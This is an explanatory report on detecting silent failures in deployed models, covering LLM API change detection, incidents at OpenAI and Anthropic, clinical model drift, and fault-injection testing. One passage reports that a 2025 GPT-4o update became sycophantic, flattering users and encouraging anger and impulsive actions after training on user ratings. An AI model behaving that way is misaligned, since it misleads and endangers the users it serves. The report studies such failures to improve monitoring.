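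Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a monitor on this idea. It sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. It takes several readings in each of two periods, averages each candidate's log probability within each period, and then averages the absolute differences between the periods. The values fluctuate even for an unchanged model, partly because a result can depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. The monitor therefore randomly shuffles the readings, as with maximum mean discrepancy, to test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

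The monitor was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by training the models further, adding noise or deleting some of their internal numbers. It could reliably detect the deletion of one number in 1,024. A test with 100 algebra questions could reliably detect deletions only when one number in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were.

Most APIs don't return token probabilities. When Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) queried services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, only 23 percent of those that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, their paper, describes an alternative that needs only the text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token of the response.

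At temperature zero, a model returns the same first token every time for an ordinary prompt, and a small change in the model rarely alters it. On a border input, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one the model returns, so both appear over repeated runs. A small change in the model breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears. To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference.

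One border input isn't enough for a reliable check. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all match each other 25 percent of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening on five independent border inputs at once is about 0.1 percent. The researchers use five prompts with three samples each and average the differences from the reference.

The table shows the sensitivity and cost of these methods. Sensitivity here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one, averaged over the altered versions. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

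| Method | Sensitivity | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| *2025 study, five models* | | |
| Token probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |
| *2026 study, nine models* | | |
| Border inputs | 90% | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | 88% | $67 |

The costs assume the price of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The costs for the 2025 study appear to cover one reading of each prompt per hour, but each test compared ten readings, so at that price it would take about ten hours after a sudden change to reach the stated sensitivity. The two studies used different models and alterations, so small differences in sensitivity between the two halves of the table mean little.

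### Silent changes in hosted models

Both groups also monitored commercial services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked token probabilities every hour for more than four months at 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them.

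The researchers had no independent record of what had changed, so they set a strict threshold. The difference between two neighbouring 24-hour windows had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

With border inputs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, though the endpoints and the threshold were different. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The newer model may well have given better answers, so this change was not necessarily a loss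 of quality. The rule for identifying a lasting change required four days of readings before and after the change, so it could not have served as a fast alarm.

Hourly checks with border inputs would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a later survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs for 78 percent of them. The method failed at two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

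Cheap probes also test very little of what a service does. A check on the first token after the letter "x" can miss a fault that appears halfway through a long answer or only in a long conversation. It can also miss a routing fault. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly check would reach one of those servers about once every five days, and that one odd reading would hardly change a 24-hour average. A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes and send them to the original model.

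### User feedback

User complaints and ratings can reveal failures that probes miss, because users make far more kinds of request than any set of probes covers. Providers already collect this feedback. But users also complain about models that are working properly, and they don't always dislike a model whose quality has dropped.

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows the second problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed the model deliberately but had not intended this effect. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken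 the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's tests before the release specifically measured sycophancy, and the results of the tests it ran generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. An alarm triggered by poor ratings would probably not have gone off either, because the fault made the answers more pleasing.

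After the release, OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Complaints are more useful if engineers can connect them to a server. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that its coding tool had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. The team saw no evidence of this in its own use or in the main product figures. It changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace each report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

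The engineers found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they removed it. A bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, too few to show in an overall figure, but users can easily notice and report a sudden switch to Korean. Other complaints had less to do with faults than with long conversations, which more users were now having. Answers became worse when the tool repeatedly summarised these conversations to save space.

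### Claude in August and September 2025

Three separate faults affected Anthropic's Claude models in the late summer of 2025, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Start | Fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
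| Wrong choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The misrouting at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because the routing was sticky, some users got many bad answers in a row, while others saw nothing wrong.

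Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It published a notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, after engineers had fixed the routing on its own service.

The third fault shows how a repair can expose another problem. On Google's TPUs, one of several kinds of chip that run Claude, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit ones. The steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a second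 bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases changes to a small group first, but these steps did not reveal the faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small first releases were also weak tests, since only about eight of every 1,000 Sonnet 4 requests would have been misrouted in early August. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

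Even when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A test with many questions would still have missed the problem if they had all gone to correctly configured servers.

All three were faults, and Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The next incident also included changes the company had made on purpose.

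### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second series of complaints to three changes in the company's products. The complaints began in early March, and Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April.

| Change | Deliberate or fault | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Deliberate | 4 March | 7 April |
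| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | Deliberate change with a bug | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | Deliberate, with an unexpected loss of quality | 16 April | 20 April |

The first change reduced how long the model reasoned before answering, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In tests, Anthropic had measured slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much shorter waits, but it misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. A better monitor would not have helped, because the team already knew what had changed and when.

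The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again at every later step. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly. The deletions also made the service reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

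This bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short test would never create. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

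The third change was an instruction for the model to use at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that was a fall from 80 to 77 percent, an unpaired comparison would need the 2,900 questions calculated earlier to detect it. But more questions would not have helped if the original tests contained no tasks where short answers reduced quality.

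All three problems were in the products built around the model, and the API was unaffected throughout. A customer who sent probe prompts through the API would therefore have found the model unchanged. To detect the second problem, a probe would have had to start a task in Claude Code, wait for over an hour, and then continue the task.

Outsiders noticed the decline but could not easily identify its causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that many users suspected the company of saving computing power. Anthropic's executives had first attributed the problems to published changes that reduced waiting times and addressed feedback about token use. One security firm reported a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. The article doesn't explain how the firm combined defects, security problems and completed tasks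 into that figure, so the drop is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3 percent.

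## What monitoring has caught and missed in hospitals

Patients rarely see the risk scores that a hospital's models give them. Doctors see many of these scores, but a wrong score can look as plausible as a right one. Hospitals therefore depend on monitoring to find silent failures, and much of the evidence on how well it works comes from X-ray departments.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers a sudden change with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada. In March 2020, previously uncommon lung changes quickly became frequent and fewer patients came in with other illnesses, and both shifts were obvious to radiologists.

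The researchers ran the images through a model that scores each one for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and compared two kinds of monitor. The first tracked accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with a finding higher than a random patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The second monitor, which needed no true outcomes, ran a two-sample test called maximum mean discrepancy on compressed versions of the images together with the model's outputs.

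The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The two-sample test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, but late, partly because each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. If too few patients had come in, the test was delayed further. The reference period also moved forward in time, so the end of the wave caused an alarm, just as the return to euros did for the bank.

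The AUROC may have stayed flat because the model ranked the new patients as well as the old ones, in which case the shift was harmless. But the model could also have failed without a noticeable change in the AUROC. The reported AUROC was an average over 14 findings, so if the figure for pneumonia alone had fallen from 0.85 to 0.71, the average would have dropped by only 0.01. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by the same amount, many more patients would pass the threshold for an alert and the AUROC would not change. The "true" findings also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and that program could have become less accurate as the reports changed.

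Hospitals that check a sample of cases by hand can also misjudge a model's error rate when their mix of patients changes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches their patients. They find an error rate of 11 percent. If the patients change to 10 percent men and 90 percent women, the true rate rises to 19 percent, but a sample of 90 men and 10 women still gives 11 percent. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that input tests are useful even where a hospital measures accuracy, because they show staff when to change the sample.

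The researchers also created changes themselves by replacing between 5 and 50 percent of the images in batches of 4,000 with images from one group of patients. The combined test on images and outputs detected the change when 5 percent of the images were replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed 30 percent. One reason may be that young patients were rare to begin with. Replacing 5 percent of the images nearly doubled their share, from 6 to about 11 percent, while replacing 30 percent raised the share of older patients only from 62 to 73 percent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, although inpatients were three times as common.

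Smaller batches made detection much harder. When the researchers added men, the test detected the change with 4,000 images once the extra share reached 40 percent, but never detected it with 500. The study's images arrived at about 130 a day, so this hospital group would need a month to collect 4,000 and four days to collect 500. A small hospital could need many months to collect 4,000. Batches of 500 were enough to detect the change during COVID-19, presumably because the disease and the fall in other visits changed the X-rays far more than a larger share of men did.

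Injected changes like these probably make detection look easier than it is. The researchers knew what had changed, and apart from the added patients, each batch was a random sample of the same images as the reference. A live monitor would also have to handle winter infections, new staff and repeated testing. Most of the injected changes barely affected the AUROC, so the experiments measure how well the tests detect input shift, not model failures.

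### Four models after deployment

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time. The last two columns of the table give three figures for each model, from before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

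| What the model predicts | Predictions | Outcome delay | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | 410,000 | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
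| A bad outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 68,000 | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. The calibration intercept measures whether the risks are too high or too low overall. The intensive-care model's intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.36, which means that its predicted risks became too high. If the slope and intercept describe one line on the log-odds scale, a patient whose predicted risk was 80 percent in the later period had an actual risk of about 65 percent.

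One of the three types of failure Kopanitsa identifies in these records is a loss of calibration while the ranking stays intact. In the first six months, the AUROC of the intensive-care and sepsis models fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. Staff act when a patient's predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, so wrong risks change who gets attention even if the patients are ranked correctly. The intensive-care model's outcomes arrived within three days, so label delay was not the main obstacle there, but a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would still have missed the problem.

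Another type is a decline linked to changes in workflow, without a comparable change in the patients. More inputs were missing when the models made predictions, mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. For the intensive-care model, the standardised coefficient linking missing inputs to the calibration slope was −0.42, compared with −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly.

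This correlation is suggestive, but two things that both worsen over time will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis does adjust for time, and changes in the missing data tended to come before or alongside the loss of calibration. But the analysis has only about 80 monthly observations, from four models over about 20 months, all at one organisation.

The third type of failure comes from late outcomes. A hospital could count missing inputs immediately, but it might keep using a failing diagnostic model for up to eight weeks before the first relevant diagnoses arrived. Because the study used past records, it shows when each decline happened but not when staff discovered it. A hospital that relied on outcomes would therefore have been unaware of each decline for at least as long as the outcomes took to arrive.

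Kopanitsa describes all the declines as gradual, but the averages suggest there may also have been a small sudden drop. The mean calibration slope was lower than in validation by 0.08 over the first three months, 0.11 over the first six and 0.14 over the first nine. If the slope had declined steadily from its validation level, the nine-month figure would be three times the three-month one. The figures fit better with a drop of about 0.05 at deployment, followed by a loss of 0.02 a month. The margins of error are about 0.03 or 0.04, so the drop may not be real, but any difference between the validation data and the live data would produce one.

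The study was also poorly suited to finding brief failures because it mainly used monthly figures, and a three-day fault affects only a tenth of a month's predictions. It left out models that hospitals had retrained or whose thresholds they had changed, although such changes are a common cause of sudden failures.

### New scanners and new software

Breaks are easier to date when a hospital installs a model or changes its equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) at 12 screening sites in London in 2023. The system read the images of 9,266 women without affecting their care. The threshold, which the team had set using data from 2016, was unsuitable from the first day.

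After about two weeks, a planned review found that the system would have recalled 11.3 percent of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other. The first human readers had recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The team reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 percent. The system ranked the images as well as it had in earlier tests, so this was another loss of calibration that the AUROC would not have revealed, even with every diagnosis available.

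Counting recalls daily could have revealed the excess sooner. The sites screened about 370 women per working day in that first period. At 6.5 percent, the system's recall rate in a larger test on past mammograms, it would have recalled about 24 of them, with a standard deviation of 5, but it recalled about 44. However, Kelly and colleagues point out that recall rates varied widely from week to week, so a limit based only on random variation would also have given false alarms.

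The test on past mammograms covered 115,973 women. The system recalled 10.9 percent of those scanned on a newer scanner model and 6.3 percent of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. Some of the difference may come from the women themselves, as only 4,692 were scanned on the newer model. But a clinic that replaced its older scanner with the newer model could see its recall rate rise suddenly.

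New software on an existing scanner can have an even larger effect. At a screening centre in north-east Scotland, four X-ray machines received a software upgrade on different dates between 2016 and 2019. Each upgrade roughly tripled the share of women that one commercial AI system would have recalled, from 8–13 percent a month to 24–39 percent. The AI system had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate hardly moved. The effect appeared only in a later analysis of stored images, so it harmed nobody. In live use, a CUSUM chart set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 women could have detected a jump from 10 to 30 percent after about 60 women, by Lorden's formula. A check on the software version, which the machine writes into every image file, would have detected the upgrade from a single image.

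These changes may be common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) examined 498 machines, most of those in the UK's screening programme. Image-processing software and settings differed between machines, and software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure how the differences affect AI systems.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, later used a newer version of the same AI system live at the Scottish centre. They paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study, but a different fault interfered. Between 27 February and 5 October 2023, the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of those eligible, never reached the AI system. An old coding error had caused the mammographers' sessions to time out after 30 minutes without activity.

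Two human readers still examined every woman's images, as usual, and the AI system served as an extra check. It helped to find 11 more cancers among the 10,889 women in the evaluation. At that rate, and allowing for images the system can't read, the fault probably prevented the early detection of four or five cancers.

Tests on the system's inputs, outputs or accuracy would probably have missed the problem, because the images that did arrive were no different from usual. de Vries and colleagues found that the women whose images went missing had similar cancer and recall rates to the other women. Comparing the number of women screened each day with the number of examinations received would have revealed the missing images.

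### Changed codes in hospital records

Hospitals have longer experience with fixed-rule alerts in their electronic records than with machine learning models. These alerts use much the same data as the models, so they can break for the same reasons. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (2018) lists changes to data codes and terminologies among the common causes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) adds software releases and workflow changes.

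Suppose a laboratory changes its code for a kidney test. A rule that still uses the old code no longer receives the result, so the doctor gets no warning about a drug that could harm the patient's kidneys. A machine learning model might substitute a default value for the missing result and keep producing risk scores.

Such faults can cause too many alerts or too few. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, including both kinds, in which the rules mishandled how a patient takes a drug. Doctors are likely to complain about an alert that keeps interrupting them for no reason. When an alert fails to appear, they see nothing to complain about, and according to the 2018 paper, these faults can go undetected for long periods.

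The longest stated delay in discovering a fault is six months, and it comes from one person's recollection. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports an interview with a computer scientist who had worked in the IT department of a medical institution. A laboratory system there had been producing wrong results, and staff discovered the fault only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The fault was in the laboratory's own system, but any model that used those results would have been wrong for just as long.

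### A simulated monitoring service

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a simulation to test software that could automate much of this work. Two commercial AI tools processed old chest X-rays, 898 at one British hospital trust and 564 at another, while FAMOS monitored the tools. The images stayed on each trust's network, and the results reached a shared dashboard after 20 seconds on average. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

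FAMOS flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual, and most of these had a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so FAMOS would flag a little under 10 percent of almost any collection.

The software also ran CUSUM charts on each finding the tools could report, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, and these produced four signals. Each chart had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts would produce about four false alarms on average, and the researchers accept that some of the signals may be false. Neither vendor updated its tool during the study and nobody deliberately introduced a fault, so the results cannot show how often FAMOS would detect a failure.

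Another part of the study examined whether people would notice a sudden failure. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' answers in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the tools was stable at the first trust but rose from about 70 to 83 percent at the second. The second group may have learned to trust the tools for good reason, or may have begun to accept answers without enough thought, which researchers call automation bias. Without true diagnoses to compare with the answers, the study could not distinguish between these explanations. If it was automation bias, doctors would become less likely to catch a sudden failure the longer a tool had worked well.

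FAMOS also lost some of its monitoring data. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late, so the results on inputs and outputs cover only the first trust. The same limit would be a serious problem for Kopanitsa's diagnostic model, because a hospital could delete the record of a prediction weeks before learning whether the prediction was right.

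### Who does the monitoring

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, including doctors, computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in hospital data. Nearly all of them knew that models can become less accurate, but none described a well-funded, structured programme for monitoring them. A chief medical informatics officer at a large academic hospital said that nobody had monitored anything about five years earlier, so the hospital began by asking for a check once a year. If a yearly check detected every failure, it would still take six months on average to find a sudden one, which is how long the laboratory fault lasted.

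The interviewees were also unsure who should do the monitoring. A machine learning researcher thought that it was not a researcher's job and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software to take it on. A legal expert worried that hospitals rely too much on doctors to catch mistakes, and compared this to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Another interviewee said that the engineers who understand a model often leave for better-paid jobs.

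The sample was small, mostly American and recruited partly through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these problems are. Some hospitals do more. Luis and colleagues cite published accounts of regular monitoring at Stanford and at the Mayo Clinic, which combines daily, weekly and annual checks.

Few hospitals publish their failures. Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals have little reason to look for them, because a hospital may avoid liability for harm it didn't know about. The London and Scottish screening faults became public through research projects, whose staff were already counting recalls and images. Outside a research project, the London fault would still have given staff many extra cases to review. A threshold wrong in the other direction would have recalled too few women, and some of the missed cancers might have gone unnoticed until the next screening, three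 years later.

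## Testing the monitoring and preparing the response

A team can test its monitoring before a real failure by deliberately breaking a copy of the system and counting how often an alarm follows. It can also prepare the repair in advance.

### Replaying traffic and injecting faults

The team starts with recorded traffic from a period with no known failures. It replays this traffic through a copy of the model and its monitors, so the test doesn't affect customers. The first run is unchanged, so any alarm counts as a false alarm. The team then repeats the run but deliberately introduces a fault at a random moment, a method called fault injection. For each trial, it records whether an alarm went off and how long after the fault began.

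*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing monitors this way, or on past incidents, before relying on them. It also suggests injecting several faults at once. Faults can overlap in production, as three did in Claude in 2025, producing confusing symptoms.

A careless replay can make monitoring look better than it is. If the recording contains the true outcomes, the replay must hold each one back until the day it arrived. Otherwise, an alarm that needs a month in practice will go off within minutes. The team must also inject the fault at the point in the data pipeline where a real one would occur. For example, if it injects missing values after the step that replaces them with zeros, they would set off an alarm that the real fault would not. The team should test on different weeks from the ones it used to set its thresholds.

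The sheet below uses illustrative figures to show how the bank might record its results. Each row covers 30 trials of 24 hours each, with different starting times, and any alarm counts as a detection.

| Injected fault | How the team injects it | Check most likely to notice | Trials with an alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed units | Multiply every amount by 100 | Range check on amounts | 30 of 30 | 3 minutes |
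| Frozen feature | Keep each card's payment count from the night before | Comparison with past counts | 3 of 30 | Not meaningful |
| Constant output | Give every payment the same low score | Alarm after 20 identical scores | 30 of 30 | 3 minutes |
| Stale model | Load last month's model | Version check | 30 of 30 | Under a minute |
| 1% misrouting | Send 1 percent of payments to a server with the wrong settings | Phone survey of 200 cardholders | 4 of 30 | Not meaningful |
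| None | Replay the traffic unchanged | None | 3 of 30, all false | Not applicable |

The unchanged traffic in the last row is the baseline for the other rows. It produced three alarms, the same number as the frozen feature, so the monitors probably didn't detect that fault. Misrouting produced four alarms, which is hardly better evidence of detection. The bank could add checks on the age of each feature and on each server's settings, then repeat the trials with new starting times.

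A replay also leaves out how people react. When a deployed model wrongly blocks payments, customers phone the bank, which might reveal the fault sooner. Thieves who find a weakness may exploit it and increase the damage.

### What 30 successful trials prove

Even 30 detections out of 30 leave room for a considerable miss rate. If the monitor misses a share p of such faults, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

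(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For 30 trials it gives 10 percent, close to the exact figure of 9.5 percent. The bank can therefore claim only that its monitor misses fewer than one in ten. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 30 trials would raise the upper limit to about 15 percent.

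The rule assumes independent trials. If the team replays the same afternoon 30 times with the same fault, a fixed check gives the same result every time, so the team has run only one trial. Varying the day, the hour, the servers and the size of the fault helps.

The result also applies only to the faults the team tried. Detecting all 30 unit changes, for example, provides no evidence that the monitoring would detect frozen features. Combining the three successful rows gives 90 trials without a miss, which suggests an upper limit of about 3 percent on the miss rate, but that limit is valid only if real failures occur in the same proportions as the tests. Past incidents are a useful source of faults nobody would have thought to test, although they include only failures that someone eventually noticed.

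The same rule applies to false alarms. After thirty fault-free days without an alarm, the bank can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that false alarms occur on fewer than 10 percent of days, which could still mean about three a month. To show with the same confidence that they occur on fewer than one day a year, it would have to replay about three years of fault-free traffic without an alarm.

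### Testing the live alarm

A monitor that passes every replay can still fail in service. A password change may stop the program that reads the scores without triggering an alert, or the alarm may go to the phone of an engineer who has left the company. As with an aircraft's fire detector, such failures can go unnoticed until the monitor is needed, and the remedy is the same scheduled test.

Suppose a bank's alarm system breaks once every 200 days on average, and nobody notices until the next test. If the bank tests the system every 90 days, it has no working alarm nearly a fifth of the time. Weekly tests reduce that to about 2 percent. For a simple weekly test, the bank can send a marked dummy payment with an impossible amount through the live system and check that the person on duty receives the alarm.

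### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

The harm from a failure continues after the alarm. Its total duration is

harm time = detection time + diagnosis time + recovery time.

Suppose the switch to cents doubles the fraud model's error rate, adding about 21 errors an hour. The range check detects the change in three minutes, engineers take four hours to find the cause, and the repair takes another hour. The model makes about 105 extra errors, only one of them before the alarm. Instant detection would prevent that one error, while cutting the diagnosis to one hour would prevent more than 60. The Cloudflare outage was similar, with detection taking minutes and diagnosis about two hours.

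Detection takes much longer than diagnosis when only the true outcomes can reveal a fault. If the bank loads last month's model and has no version check, detection takes about a month, and a few hours of diagnosis add little to the total. A team should estimate all three times for each fault on its test sheet before deciding what to improve.

An engineer who suspects that the latest release caused a failure can undo it before diagnosing the failure, which ends the harm sooner if the guess is right. The engineer should first save the logs and a copy of that release, because undoing it may remove evidence needed for the diagnosis.

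### Connecting an alarm to its cause

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why an alarm alone is hard to interpret. An online shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and one day the recorded page visits from younger users drop sharply. Three different causes could produce the same statistical alarm, and each needs a different response. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the shop can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the shop needs to retrain the model. If someone has changed a data format, the shop has to repair the data feed.

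To distinguish them, the engineer needs information from outside the model, such as the marketing calendar, the age of each feature and the error logs of the data feed. The most useful record is probably a list of every recent change and its exact time, including releases, new settings, database permissions and changes announced by other teams. A program can attach the changes from the preceding hours to each alarm. In August 2025, such a list might have helped Anthropic connect a sharp rise in complaints with a routing change made the same day.

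In a busy organisation, timing alone is only weak evidence that a change caused an alarm. If engineers make 48 changes a day, about six fall within any three-hour period, whether or not one of them caused the alarm. Comparing slices can narrow the list of possible causes. For example, if only four servers show the fault and only one recent change affected exactly those four, engineers have a good reason to undo that change first. Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that stays with it through every program, so that engineers can trace a bad answer back to the step that went wrong.

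### Staged release

In a staged release, a team applies a change to a small share of traffic first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. This mainly reduces the harm done while the team waits for outcomes. If a new version of the fraud model doubles the error rate and the true outcomes take 30 days to arrive, sending it only 1 percent of payments results in about 150 extra errors during the wait instead of 15,000.

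Staging helps much less when outcomes arrive immediately. By the earlier estimate, a CUSUM chart needs about 310 labelled predictions to detect this change. The new version makes about 16 extra errors over that many predictions, whether they take 45 minutes at full traffic or three days at 1 percent. Running it at 1 percent still limits the harm during diagnosis and recovery.

A staged release also provides a fair comparison, because the old and new versions run at the same time. A rush of Christmas shopping affects both, so if the team assigns payments to the two versions at random, the rush can't by itself explain a difference between them.

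Small rollout stages can miss rare faults, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and may not reveal faults that occur only under heavy traffic. Staging also can't protect the bank from other teams' changes, such as the switch to cents, unless the upstream team introduces its changes gradually too. Teams should stage new data files and settings as well as new models, since Cloudflare's outage began with a file that went to its whole network.

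### Going back, falling back and switching off

The quickest way to fix a bad release is often to return automatically to the last good version. The bank has to keep that version ready to run, along with the data formats it expects, and practise the switch. It also has to define "good", because if a fault has been present for three releases, a program that returns to the previous version will restore a faulty one.

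An older model doesn't help when the inputs are wrong, because it would receive the amounts in cents too. The bank then needs a simple fallback rule that doesn't use the broken input. For example, it could ask for extra confirmation when a card is used for the first time in a new country. The rule would miss more fraud than a working model, but it might do better than a model that receives wrong amounts.

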